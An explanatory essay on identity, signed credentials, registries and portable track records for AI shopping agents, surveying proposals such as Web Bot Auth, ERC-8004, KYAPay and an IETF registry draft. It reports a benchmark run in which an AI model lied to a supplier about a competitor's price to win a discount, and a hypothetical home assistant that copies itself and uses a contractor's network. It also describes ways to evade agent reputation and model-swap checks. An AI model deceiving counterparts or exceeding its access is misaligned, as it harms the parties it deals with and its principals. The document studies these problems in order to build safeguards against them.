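# Registries, credentials and portable track records for AI agents

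## What would have to be true for an agent's conduct to follow it?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, for a person or organisation, called its principal. The agent's operator runs it and is responsible for it. The operator may be the principal but is often a software company. The agent's counterpart is the merchant, person or other agent it deals with. Since 2024, researchers, standards bodies, payment networks and blockchain developers have proposed identifiers, signed credentials, public ratings and other ways for counterparts to learn about an agent before dealing with it. Most of the schemes now in use establish who sent an agent and what it may do. A further step is to keep a record of the agent's behaviour that counterparts elsewhere could consult.

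Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) contains a small example of the conduct such a record would have to capture. The test gave each AI model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it could. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda after the supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then falsely told a competing supplier in writing that its current supplier charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

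Suppose the same thing happened on a real online marketplace. The seller finds out that evening and complains, and the marketplace closes the agent's account. The next morning the agent opens an account on a different marketplace and again quotes prices to a seller, who has to decide whether to believe the prices.

The supposition is plausible. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained for 69 of the company's employees for a week and closed 186 deals for real goods, worth just over $4,000 in total, without any employee signing off on a deal. Strangers trading for profit would have less reason to behave well than these employees, who were colleagues and volunteers in a market that Anthropic did not set up to be especially adversarial.

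### Three questions about a stranger

The seller on the second marketplace may want to know who the agent is, which is a question of authentication. The seller may also want to know what the agent is allowed to do, such as whether its principal let it spend $300, which is a question of authorisation. And the seller may want to know how the agent has behaved so far, which would take a track record, meaning stored evidence of the agent's past conduct. An agent's track record is portable if the parties it deals with elsewhere can read and use it.

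An agent that lied yesterday can still identify itself truthfully and stay within its permissions today. "Know Your Agent", or KYA, is the general term for checks on who operates an agent and what it is authorised to do, named after the Know Your Customer checks that banks run. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends that public services and businesses verify the operator's digital signature, confirm that the principal's permission covers the exact action and is still in force, and then apply their own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible. The false soda quote would probably pass these checks, because the operator is genuine, the principal did want soda, and the order is an ordinary size. Loosemore's scheme also produces a receipt for each action, which could be used to build a track record, but the receipt goes to the principal and not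 to the next seller.

Reyzelman (2026) makes the same point in *Intent, Not Identity*, arguing that the identity layer being built for agents on the web shows who is knocking at the door but not whether to open it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes a little closer to addressing conduct. Under its principle of "traceable identity", it should be possible to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. An investigator tracing an action after something has gone wrong can demand logs, but a seller choosing between two unknown buyers will never see them.

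How much a scheme has to record therefore depends on its purpose, and people have not agreed on one. Identifying agents came up repeatedly at a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. After the meeting, Flanagan (2026) was still asking, in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, why anyone wants to identify agents.

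One reason is that honesty can cost an agent's principal money. In the soda case, the false quote was worth 35 cents a can, about a quarter of the price, and an agent that gave the true figure would have had to bargain from $1.35. With a supplier it deals with every week, an honest agent might earn some of that back, because the supplier learns that its figures are reliable and stops checking them. A stranger on another marketplace doesn't know this and will offer the honest agent the same terms as a liar. If enough agents lie, those terms will allow for lying. Without a record, fair dealing earns the agent nothing from strangers, and its principal bears the cost. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes reputation as an intangible asset that raises an agent's future earnings, but it can only do so if future counterparts can see it.

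An honest agent doesn't always earn less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, made the most money in the vending test, an average of $15,515 against $9,235 for Opus 5.5. The two models differ in much besides honesty, so their totals are weak evidence of how much lying earns, though they do suggest that skill can matter more.

### Signatures, credentials and registries

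Authentication is harder for agents than for people. People log in with something they are, have or know, such as a fingerprint, a phone or a password. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that all of these lead back to a single body that persists and is hard to clone. An agent has nothing comparable, and its operator can copy it at will. An agent can put its name in every request, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that any attacker could mimic the name.

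The usual remedy is a public-key signature. The operator generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the message.

In a small example of RSA, one of the oldest such schemes, the agent's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. To sign the message "2", the agent computes 2⁷ = 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. It sends the message with 29 attached. The seller, who has only the public key, computes 29³ = 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to "5" on the way, the check would fail. In practice, the software first condenses a message of any length into a single number. Finding the private key requires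 factoring the first number in the public key, which is easy for 33 (3 × 11) but impractical for real keys, where that number is hundreds of digits long.

A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed this message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the message is true or reveal who holds the key. To establish who holds the key, the seller needs a third party to vouch that this public key belongs to that firm. Chan and colleagues also list "instance spoofing" among the threats to an ID system, in which an attacker attaches a genuine, properly signed ID to a different agent. This is a serious weakness for a track record, since an operator could lend a well-regarded agent's ID to a worse one.

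In these proposals, an identifier is a unique string that refers to one agent. Others can attach information to it, much as maintenance records are linked to an aircraft's tail number. The identifier can be a random number, and by itself it gives no assurance about the agent.

A credential is a signed statement about an agent that a counterpart can check, for example that a named firm operates the agent or that its principal has allowed it to spend up to $300. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for credentials that expire and that agents cannot pass on. That is sensible security, but a long-lived record then has to be attached to something other than the credential, which will expire in a week or an hour.

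An attestation is a signed claim by one party about an agent's properties or conduct. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade over blockchains, includes "negative credentials", which are attestations of misbehaviour. The cheated soda seller could issue one. Its signature would show who made the accusation, but not whether it was fair. Favourable attestations have the same limit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. One analysis cited in the paper found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

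A registry is a list that links identifiers to keys, operators, credentials or ratings, so a seller can look these up from the identifier an agent presents. Being listed may mean very little. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) observes that an entry in a blockchain registry is durable evidence that somebody created an identity, but doesn't show that the identity belongs to a distinct operator or that the agent does anything.

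Two forms of abuse exploit this. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many, for example to give its own agent a hundred good ratings. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. In whitewashing, a party drops an identity with a bad record and starts again under a new one. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that identities are essentially free in open networks where an identity is just a public key, so both abuses are easy there.

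### Five conditions

For yesterday's false quote to reach today's seller and make a difference, five things would have to hold:

1. The agent's identity persists from one deal, and one marketplace, to the next.
2. That identity is tied to someone who bears the loss when the record turns bad.
3. Somebody records the agent's conduct truthfully.
4. Counterparts elsewhere can read the record.
5. Counterparts act on what they read.

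An agent's conduct can follow it only if its identity persists. Whitewashing, in which an agent sheds a bad record by taking a new identity, breaks that persistence, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation alone may fail to discipline an agent whose identity is easy to reset. The access credentials that software uses today were not designed to provide a persistent identity. An OAuth token, which a website issues to let a program use someone's account, is specific to that service, and Chan and colleagues note that it cannot link an agent's activity across the different parties it deals with.

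A person or firm must bear the loss because an agent is not a legal entity. Nobody can sue the agent, and a bad rating harms it only insofar as it harms that person or firm. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, and compare it to the registries that connect a car's number plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when, say, a court case required it. Some proposals also have the operator deposit a stake, which it loses if misconduct is established.

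Truthful recording requires keeping out dishonest ratings, since friends can inflate an agent's score and rivals can run it down. It also requires counterparts who know what happened to them, and honest ones often do not. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text in front of the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. It could call the soda quote a lie because it had the model's own working to read, whereas the supplier had only an email. In the *Project Deal* runs where Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model, that model sold the same items for $3.64 less on average, yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the even middle. No one there had been cheated, so this is only indirect evidence, but ratings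 from people who cannot tell a worse deal from a better one would make a poor record. A record can also mislead when every entry in it is true. An agent can build up a good score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns, and then use that score to commit one large fraud.

Technical barriers can prevent an agent's record from being read elsewhere. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found, for instance, that public agent ratings on one blockchain do not carry over to another, even under a shared standard. People who can read the record must also judge what it shows about a different task. *The Agent Economy* gives the example of an agent that has a good history of reviewing computer code but may be a poor writer. Knowing how well it does either may not help a soda seller judge whether it will pay.

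Finally, sellers have to treat agents differently according to what the record contains. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a system in which low-trust agents would work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while well-regarded ones would operate with little intervention. An honest agent would recover the 35 cents through differences like these. But showing a record may remain optional. Loosemore expects that many agents will present no badge, and that some will work through the customer's own browser, where a business may be unable to tell them from the customer. If sellers give an agent with no history the same terms as one with a good history, an agent with a bad history can escape the consequences by not showing it.

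## What does an agent's identifier name: the model, the running copy or the operator?

When the soda seller complains about the false quote, the marketplace has to choose which identifier to file the complaint under. If it chooses the model that wrote the quote, Claude Opus 5.5, the complaint counts against every agent that uses that model. It could instead choose the running copy that sent the email, the shopping software that the copy belongs to, or the company that operates it. The next seller will find a different record in each case.

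### Naming a single session

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes IDs that consist of an identifier and attributes, which can be any information about whatever the identifier names. Attributes might include past incidents, safety test results, the AI system's current instructions, and any other agents it has created. The ID can contain this information or link to a database that holds it.

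Chan and colleagues use the identifier to name an "instance", which corresponds to an initial user and a history of interaction, or roughly one user's chat session. Two people talking to the same model have two instances, and a user who regenerates an answer creates another. The identifier covers only one instance because instances of the same model can behave differently. For example, an attacker may have hijacked one but not the others.

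An AI system's ID could link to incidents at several levels, just as an aircraft's tail number can lead to records about one Boeing 747 or about all 747s. The narrowest level covers a single instance. Wider levels cover all of the same user's instances, every session with one version of GPT-4, or all versions of GPT-4.

One tentative proposal for a first scheme would keep an incident database for the whole system and add separate records for each instance only once instances last longer. A seller who looked up a buyer's ID would learn how the system had behaved for all its users, but very little about that particular buyer.

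The seller would also need to know that the ID is genuine and belongs to the agent presenting it. Chan and colleagues describe two threats besides instance spoofing, which is the use of a genuine ID for a different agent. In tampering, an attacker alters the ID on its way to the counterpart. In ID spoofing, an attacker makes up an ID and claims that a trusted author issued it. Encrypted connections guard against tampering and digital signatures expose made-up IDs, but preventing instance spoofing requires tying the ID to each output. None of these measures stops an owner from willingly lending out an ID. Chan and colleagues expect some owners to hold back because a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation, but an ID for a session that ends the same day has little reputation to protect.

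Their working definition of an instance also leaves out memory, which many agents now carry from one session to the next. An agent that opened a new session for every job would therefore have a separate record for each one. In most later proposals, the identifier names something that outlasts the session.

### Eight hundred good jobs

Suppose an agent orders supplies for a restaurant chain and has completed 800 jobs without a complaint. If each job had a 0.4% chance of a complaint, the chance of no complaints in 800 jobs would be 0.996⁸⁰⁰, or about 4%. A seller can therefore be fairly confident that the complaint rate is below 0.4%, provided that job 801 comes from the same source as the other 800.

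The operator then replaces the underlying model, rewrites the agent's instructions, and sells the agent to another firm, which makes ten copies of it. What happens to the agent's track record depends on what the record is attached to.

| Change | Does the old record still predict conduct? | Record on the model version | Record on the instance | Record on the software product | Record on the operator |
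|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Weakly | Stays with the old model | ID changes | Kept | Kept |
| New instructions | Depends on the instructions | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| New owner | At first, then less | Kept | Kept | Kept | Stays with the seller of the agent |
| Ten copies | At first, for all of them | All share it | Original keeps it, copies get new IDs | All share it | All share it |

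GPT-6 Astra never lied in the vending test and Opus 5.5 did, which gives a seller reason to distrust the old record after a change of model. A cautious seller might count only the jobs since the change. If there have been 20, all clean, the seller can rule out complaint rates above about 15% but not rates much lower than that (0.85²⁰ is also about 4%). Ignoring the first 800 jobs seems too harsh, though, because the agent still has the same tools, spending limits and memory of past suppliers. A record attached to the new model version would show the behavior of many other agents that use it. That record may be the best guide to whether the agent will lie about a price, but it wouldn't show whether the restaurant chain pays its bills.

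A change of instructions is harder to deal with, because the record carries over whether it belongs to the model, the running copy or the operator. An operator might replace "never quote a price you can't document" with "get the lowest price you can", which could affect the agent's honesty as much as a new model would, and sellers wouldn't know. Chan and colleagues list the instructions among the attributes an ID could contain, but note that instructions can include sensitive information about the user. Few buyers, for example, would want a seller to read their negotiating limits.

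Just after a firm sells an agent, the software and instructions are still the same, so the agent's history is still informative. It becomes less informative as the new owner makes changes. A track record stays with the firm that earned it only if the record is attached to the operator.

The ten copies start as the same agent too, and the record is about equally good evidence about each of them until their memories diverge. But if every copy inherits the full record, the ten will display 8,000 good jobs, none of which they did. The owner could also let one copy cheat, shut it down and carry on with the rest. If the copies start with no record, an honest firm that needs more agents for the busy season loses the benefit of its record. Sharing one record among all the copies avoids both problems, but only if somebody knows that the copies belong together.

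Chan and colleagues would give each copy a new ID linked to the original's ID. They acknowledge that a user can avoid the link by pasting the old session's inputs into a new session. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that agents can currently create lasting copies of themselves without registration or any record of the authority under which each copy acts.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and enlists several other AI systems. Three months later, the police arrive because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the helpers no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent named in the log. Investigators must decide whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen before they can assign blame.

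### Attempts to define the agent itself

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent so that it remains the same agent when its model changes. Their persistent agent consists of an identity, a private memory and a "body" of code, prompts and tools. The model, the computer the agent runs on and the chat account through which people reach it can all be replaced. Changing the prompts creates a new version of the same agent, but an independently governed copy is a new agent.

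They tried this on an agent already in use, with accumulated memory. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, then switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, which changed both the model and the software around it, and then moved it from Slack to Telegram. The agent kept its identity, memory, code version and 22 past task numbers. In a separate supervised study, they ran five round trips from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. Each time, the agent resumed a simple arithmetic task where it had left off and finished it at the first attempt.

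These tests show that an operator can carry an agent's files and unfinished work across a change of model. Zhao and Zhao say the tests don't show that the agent behaves the same way afterwards. A registry that adopted this definition would let the supply agent keep its 800 jobs after the change, even though those jobs would have lost much of their value as evidence.

Their treatment of copies is more useful for a track record. They note that a stable name cannot show which copy is the real one, because anyone who copies the agent's directory to a second server also copies the name. In their scheme, the software therefore blocks the old copy before the new one starts, so that only one has the authority to continue as the agent. This works among operators who follow the rules, but it does not cover a copy that somebody has taken elsewhere with its own working passwords.

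*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition. An agent's identity within one domain, such as a trading platform or a supply chain, is the set of certain facts on file about it there. Its total identity is the collection of these sets, each labelled with its domain. The labels would suit a portable record, because a reader could tell a good trading history from a good history of handling shipments.

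Within a domain, every agent must have an identifier, and distinct agents must have different ones. A fingerprint of the model's weights doesn't qualify, since all agents built on the same release share it. Ramil and colleagues instead use an identifier derived from the agent's public key. Their definition doesn't specify when two running copies count as distinct agents. Ten copies of the supply agent will be identified as one agent if the owner gives them all the same private key, and as ten if each gets its own.

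Ramil and colleagues also try to catch operators who secretly change the model. Outsiders can't check the registered fingerprint against the running model without seeing the weights, so the scheme compares the agent's behaviour with a baseline. In their example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the alarm goes off when a response time differs from 200 by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. They prove that a changed model escapes detection if it keeps every monitored quantity within its tolerance. A new model that replied at the usual speed but gave false prices would therefore escape detection unless somebody was also measuring how often its prices were false.

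Existing internet standards contain the same ambiguity. Flanagan reports that the OAuth and workload identity working groups discussed the identifiers OAuth assigns to programs in a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco. Engineers have not always been precise about whether such an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a subagent for part of a task, and asks what a service dealing with the subagent needs to know. The service may need only proof of the subagent's permission before granting access, but to add an entry to a track record, it would also need to know whose record to put it in.

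### Buying a good record

In one prominent type of registry, an agent's identity is property that its owner can sell. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a standard for listing and rating agents on the Ethereum blockchain, identified an agent by a number, a web domain and a blockchain address, and mentioned transferable tokens only as a possible future direction. A later draft made every agent a token of the kind people use to trade digital art. The owner can transfer the token, and any marketplace that handles such tokens can list it. The buyer also gets the agent's ratings, because the registry stores feedback under the token's number.

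A sale leaves traces. The blockchain company QuickNode (2026) explains that one address owns the token and the agent signs with a separate wallet. According to RNWY, a website that describes the standard, the registry removes this wallet from the agent's entry when the token changes hands, and the new owner has to verify one again. The old ratings remain, and someone careful dealing with the agent could look up the transfer date and ignore them. However, the summary function in the later draft returns a single average, which users can filter by reviewer and tag but not by date.

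A related proposal on Ethereum would bind an agent's identity to another token, such as a collectible character, and whoever bought that token would gain control of the agent. The sale would be easier to miss because the ownership entry in the agent registry would not change.

The token also doesn't fix which model the agent uses. In the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't include its language model, which can greatly change how the agent behaves. Someone could therefore buy the supply agent's token, put a different model with different instructions behind it, and present 800 good ratings to the next seller. Some sales would be harmless, such as when a firm closes and another takes over its agent unchanged. But a good record is also worth money to someone planning a single large fraud, and nothing in the registry distinguishes the two buyers.

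Identifiers that can't be traded as tokens would only partly solve this. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, calls for permanent identifiers that nobody may reassign to another agent. At the highest levels of assurance, each identity also needs its own physical security device, so ten copies with separate identities would need ten devices, which makes copying much more expensive. But the identity is meant to outlast any particular operator, so an agent sold with its device would presumably keep its history.

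### Should the record belong to the operator?

Attaching the record to the operator avoids many of these problems. The record survives a change of model, stays with the firm that earned it when an agent is sold, and doesn't multiply when the firm makes copies. The operator is also the one who can respond to a bad record, by choosing a different model or rewriting the instructions. A dishonest operator could set up a new company to escape its past, but this usually takes more effort than generating a new key.

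Legal responsibility is another reason to tie an agent's identifier to a human. Arbel and colleagues argue that courts cannot hold anyone liable for an AI's actions without a link between those actions and a responsible human, which they call "thin identity". Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, criticizes existing identity systems for authenticating software without providing a model for anchoring it to a human. This link does not guarantee compensation, however. Ramil and colleagues concede that their scheme can prove who is liable but cannot make that person pay more than the money he or she has locked up in advance.

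The main drawback of an operator's record is that it pools agents that may have little in common. Suppose a software company runs 100 agents for 100 customers, each doing the same number of jobs. Ninety-nine of them draw complaints on 0.1% of their jobs. The other agent, whose customer told it to bluff, draws complaints on 10%. The company's overall rate is then about 0.2%. A seller who deals with the bluffing agent faces a risk fifty times that rate, and the honest customers are judged by a rate twice as high as their own agents'.

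Pooling also favours large firms. A firm with 10,000 clean jobs can show that its complaint rate is very probably below 0.03%. An equally honest newcomer with 50 can show only that its rate is probably below 6%. A single complaint then raises the newcomer's measured rate to about 2% and the large firm's to 0.01%. Chan and colleagues foresee a similar pressure on people who run agents on their own machines. If services start to require IDs that are hard to get, these people could be locked out or have to use a company's agent instead.

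Arbel and colleagues raise a different objection, that holding humans responsible will not be enough. They compare this approach to a legal system in which only Wal-Mart could be liable for a murder committed by one of its employees. The employer often can't foresee such an act, but the employee can refrain from it. They think capable AI agents will also refrain from harmful acts if the penalty interferes with the agents' own goals. For this to work, the law needs what they call "thick identity", a durable identifier that corresponds to an agent with coherent goals.

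One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It would hold its own money and computing power, and every official act would carry its digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have reason to share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's resources. A track record could attach to the company, and copies acting under its certificate would share both the record and the losses. However, the proposal relies on a prediction about how AIs would respond to incentives, which depends on their caring about the company's long-term resources. The human owners could presumably also sell the company, along with its reputation.

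For ordinary use, it seems best to file each complaint under the operator and add the product, model version and instance, much as Chan and colleagues' levels allow. A seller could then start with the operator's record and narrow it to jobs done with the current model. But the information about the model would usually come from the operator. An operator that had quietly switched to a cheaper, less honest model could leave the old entry in place, and behavioural checks would catch the switch only some of the time. The finer levels are therefore only as reliable as the operator, which is another reason for sellers to look at the operator's record first.

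## How does an agent prove who it is and who sent it?

A seller has to know which operator sent an agent before it can look up that operator's record. Websites have mostly identified visiting software by the name it gives, which anyone can copy, and by the internet address it connects from. The address often belongs to a cloud company that rents machines to many customers, so it may have a bad reputation because of an earlier customer. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that operators sign their agents' requests instead.

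### One signed web request

Their proposal, Web Bot Auth, uses RFC 9421, an existing internet standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. An IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, but it is not yet a standard and may still change.

Suppose the restaurant chain's supply agent orders 200 cans of soda through a seller's website. The signing and checking go as follows:

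1. Before any order, the operator creates a private key and a public key. It publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed place on its own website.
2. The agent's software writes a short text containing the seller's domain name, the address of the key directory, a fingerprint of the public key, and the signature's creation and expiry times. It signs this text with the private key.
3. The agent sends the order with three extra lines: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the directory's address.
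4. The seller's server downloads the directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks out the key with the matching fingerprint.
5. The server puts together the same text from the order it received. It then checks that the signature fits the text and has not expired.

The fourth step is unsafe if a server stores every key it has downloaded and searches them by fingerprint alone. An attacker could get its own key into the store by sending one request that names its own directory, then sign a second request with that key while giving the restaurant chain's directory as the address. The server would find the key, accept the signature and attribute the attacker's actions to the restaurant chain. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up each key by both address and fingerprint.

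Many sellers will leave these checks to another company. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes how Cloudflare would run them for merchants when shopping agents registered with Visa or Mastercard visit. Cloudflare could do this for both companies' agents because both schemes build on Web Bot Auth. It would also reject any request that repeats a nonce, a value an agent should use only once, although Web Bot Auth does not require one.

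### What a valid signature proves

If the checks succeed, the seller knows that somebody holding a key from that directory signed the short text. Meunier and Major state that this does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

The signature must cover the seller's domain name, but it may not cover the page or the number of cans. If it doesn't, anyone who got hold of the request could attach the same signature to an order for 10,000 cans, and the order would pass until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. An operator can also protect the order by signing the page's address and a digest, a short code computed from the message's contents that changes if anyone alters them. Meunier and Major don't make the digest compulsory, because most automated requests only fetch a page, and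 computing it would slow down agents that send large files.

The option to cover the digest with the signature matters for a track record. Suppose an agent tells a seller through a web form that its current supplier charges $1.00 a can. If the signature covers the digest, the seller can keep the message and show a marketplace that the operator's key signed that price. Without the digest, the seller can show only that the agent contacted it, and the operator can deny the quote. Either way, the seller would still need evidence of what the supplier charged.

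The signature lets a seller recognise a returning agent. In Web Bot Auth, the agent's identifier is the directory's address, which stays the same across sites and when the operator changes keys. Two sellers who compared their records could therefore tell that they had dealt with the same party. But Meunier and Major leave out of scope any mechanism for one site to pass an opinion about an agent to another.

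An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up a new one. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, so they do not try to prevent this. A new address can be free, since each subdomain of a website counts as a separate identifier. A cautious seller could treat all the subdomains of one domain as a single party, but on a shared hosting service this would group unrelated operators together.

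The operator also decides how many agents share an address. If a software company uses one directory for all 100 of its customers' agents, sellers cannot tell from the signature which one bluffs.

A thief who copies the private key can damage the operator's record as well. The operator's only remedy is to remove the key from its directory, but sites with a stored copy will keep accepting the key until they refresh that copy. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, a site may keep its copy for a day, so the thief's conduct could still count against the operator for up to a day after it noticed the theft.

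### Domain names, certificates and public logs

The seller can see from a directory's address which domain the agent comes from. This is useful if the seller already knows the restaurant chain's website, but it learns very little from an unfamiliar domain. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which operators would state who they are, what their agents are for and how often the agents will send requests. Operators write this file themselves, so it is only as reliable as they are.

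A certificate is a statement, signed by a third party called a certificate authority, that links a name to a public key. Before signing, the authority checks that the applicant controls a domain or, in some cases, that a company legally exists. *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) would let agents send such certificates with their signed requests. The seller then depends on the authority. If an attacker tricks the authority into certifying the wrong key, the seller will accept the attacker's agent, and the real operator may never find out.

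Public logs are meant to expose such mistakes. A transparency log is a list that anyone can read. Its keeper can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove them. In the usual design, software computes a digest of each entry, then repeatedly combines the digests in pairs until one digest represents the whole list. Changing any entry would change that final digest. To prove that an entry is in a list of about a million, the keeper needs to supply only 20 digests, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. An operator can watch the log and report it if somebody else registers a key under the operator's name.

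Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes an open specification linking domain names, certificates and records in a transparency log. In its example, the agent's name combines a version number with a domain. The other party checks that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current and that the agent holds the key. The specification leaves the agent's permissions to each application.

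The public specifications are still drafts. If operators adopted them, the log could make whitewashing easier to spot, because a seller could see that a supposedly established buyer had registered its name only last week. The log would not show why the buyer had registered a new name.

### Identifiers that the agent's owner controls

A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a string that leads to a document containing public keys. The owner can host the document on a website or record it on a blockchain. In the simplest version, the owner's software computes the string from the key. Nobody has to approve a new DID, and someone who checks only the DID learns no more about its owner than they would from a bare key.

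The information about the owner comes from verifiable credentials. Suppose a bank checks the restaurant chain's company registration and signs a statement that the agent with a certain DID acts for that company. When the agent wants to buy, it shows the seller this statement and uses the private key for its DID to sign a fresh random number the seller provides. A thief who copied the statement could not sign the number without that key. The seller must decide whether to trust the bank, but doesn't have to contact it during the sale.

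The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* describes KYA-OS, a framework that applies these tools to agents. Vouched, an identity verification company, donated it to the foundation in March 2026, and a task force there is still refining it. KYA-OS has three levels of conformance. Level 1 lets firms keep their existing identifiers, so a vendor that advertises KYA-OS support may offer no more than an ordinary login token. Level 2 adds full checking of DIDs, credentials for delegated permissions, and revocation. Level 3 adds audit records that nobody can alter.

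The foundation reports that its membership is growing and that agents have completed purchases in demonstrations. These are signs of interest, but the foundation doesn't say how many agents or merchants use KYA-OS.

### Naming the person behind the agent

*KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026) starts with the person's identity rather than a cryptographic key. An issuer verifies the principal's identity, much as a bank would, along with the agent and its hosting platform. It then signs a short-lived token identifying all three, which the agent shows to the seller. Agarwal works for Skyfire, the company developing the format. The fourth revision of the draft came out on 16 November 2026 as an individual submission, which means no IETF working group has adopted it.

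By default, the seller doesn't learn the principal's name. The token contains a made-up identifier for the principal and another for the agent, and both are different at every seller. The issuer may add a name or an email address only if the seller needs it for the transaction and the principal has agreed. The platform's identity and the agent's name are the same at every seller.

Giving each seller a different code for the same person protects buyers' privacy, but it also limits what sellers can learn from one another. If the soda seller warned a second seller about principal "6d2f", the second seller would know that person under a different code. It could recognise the platform, but blocking the platform would also block all its other customers. If the agent worked for only one principal, the agent's name would help identify that principal, though the platform could presumably register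 the agent again under a new name.

The issuer can connect the codes. Agarwal and Jones require it to keep a record of each token it issues, including the identifiers for the principal, platform and agent, and the checks behind them. These records would help settle a dispute over who sent an agent, but they do not show how the agent behaved.

The closest thing to a record of conduct is a proposal in *Using KYAPay Tokens* (Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, 2026) that a seller's security provider could report bad behaviour to the issuer, which could then refuse to issue more tokens to that principal, agent or platform. Lying to one seller could then have consequences at every seller that relied on the same issuer, without any of them seeing a record. The draft recommends that the issuer look for corroboration before acting, but it doesn't specify how to submit a report, what evidence a report needs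 or how the issuer would guard against false ones. It also includes no shared list of refusals, so a principal that one issuer had refused might be able to go to another.

Anyone who obtains an ordinary KYAPay token can use it. The main protection is that each token works at only one seller and for a short time, which is five minutes for a sample token. Agarwal and Jones recommend that sellers allow for clock errors of up to 30 seconds in either direction, so a stolen token with that lifetime could work for six minutes.

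For better protection, the issuer can put the agent's public key in the token, and the agent must then sign each request with the matching private key. The signature shows that the sender holds the key that the token links to the agent. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in July that signing every request was still too burdensome to make compulsory. Secure chips sign slowly, while keys kept in ordinary software are easier to steal.

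Agarwal and Jones also mention early production deployments, but their draft contains no figures for them.

### Tying an identity to a physical device

By contrast, Drake's Agent Identity Registry System gives each agent one permanent identifier to use with every counterpart. The identifier consists of 20 random consonants, so that nobody can get one that spells a name. Otherwise people might register thousands of identifiers for free and keep the attractive ones to sell.

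The version of 27 October 2026 has five levels of assurance. The top two require a separate device for each identity, either a TPM (a security chip built into many computers) or a smart card or security token. The manufacturer must have certified the device, and nobody can reuse it for another identity at these levels, even after the first agent has stopped operating. The other three levels have no such limit and cover keys held in a phone's secure enclave, by a cloud provider or in ordinary software. Anyone can therefore join without special hardware, but a seller worried about fake reviewers should give weight only to the top two levels.

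Even there, the seller relies on the registrar, the company that enrols agents and checks their devices. A dishonest registrar could invent device numbers and label software keys as hardware keys. Drake acknowledges that the central registry could not detect this by itself, so the design relies on accreditation and audits.

The permanent record contains the agent's identifier, its devices and keys, and whether it is still operating. The registry must leave out reputation, certifications and the operator's contact details. Outside services could attach ratings to the identifier, and sellers could share these easily because they would all see the same identifier. But a cheated seller might not be able to find out from the registry whom to pursue. A registrar may hold the operator's details, but Drake does not require it to collect them.

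Drake also deliberately gives no company or authority the power to revoke an identity, so an agent that cheats keeps its identifier. This helps preserve track records, because if an identity were deleted, sellers would lose access to the history attached to it. Sellers would have to protect themselves by reading that history and refusing to deal with agents that have cheated.

The proposal is experimental, and no IETF working group has adopted it. The body that would govern the registry does not exist yet. Drake's company runs the only registrar listed in the draft, and Drake operates both listed services that accept its credentials. That registrar still uses an older procedure for enrolling computers with security chips. Drake has tested the new procedure only in a proof of concept on four chips.

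### Permission for one task

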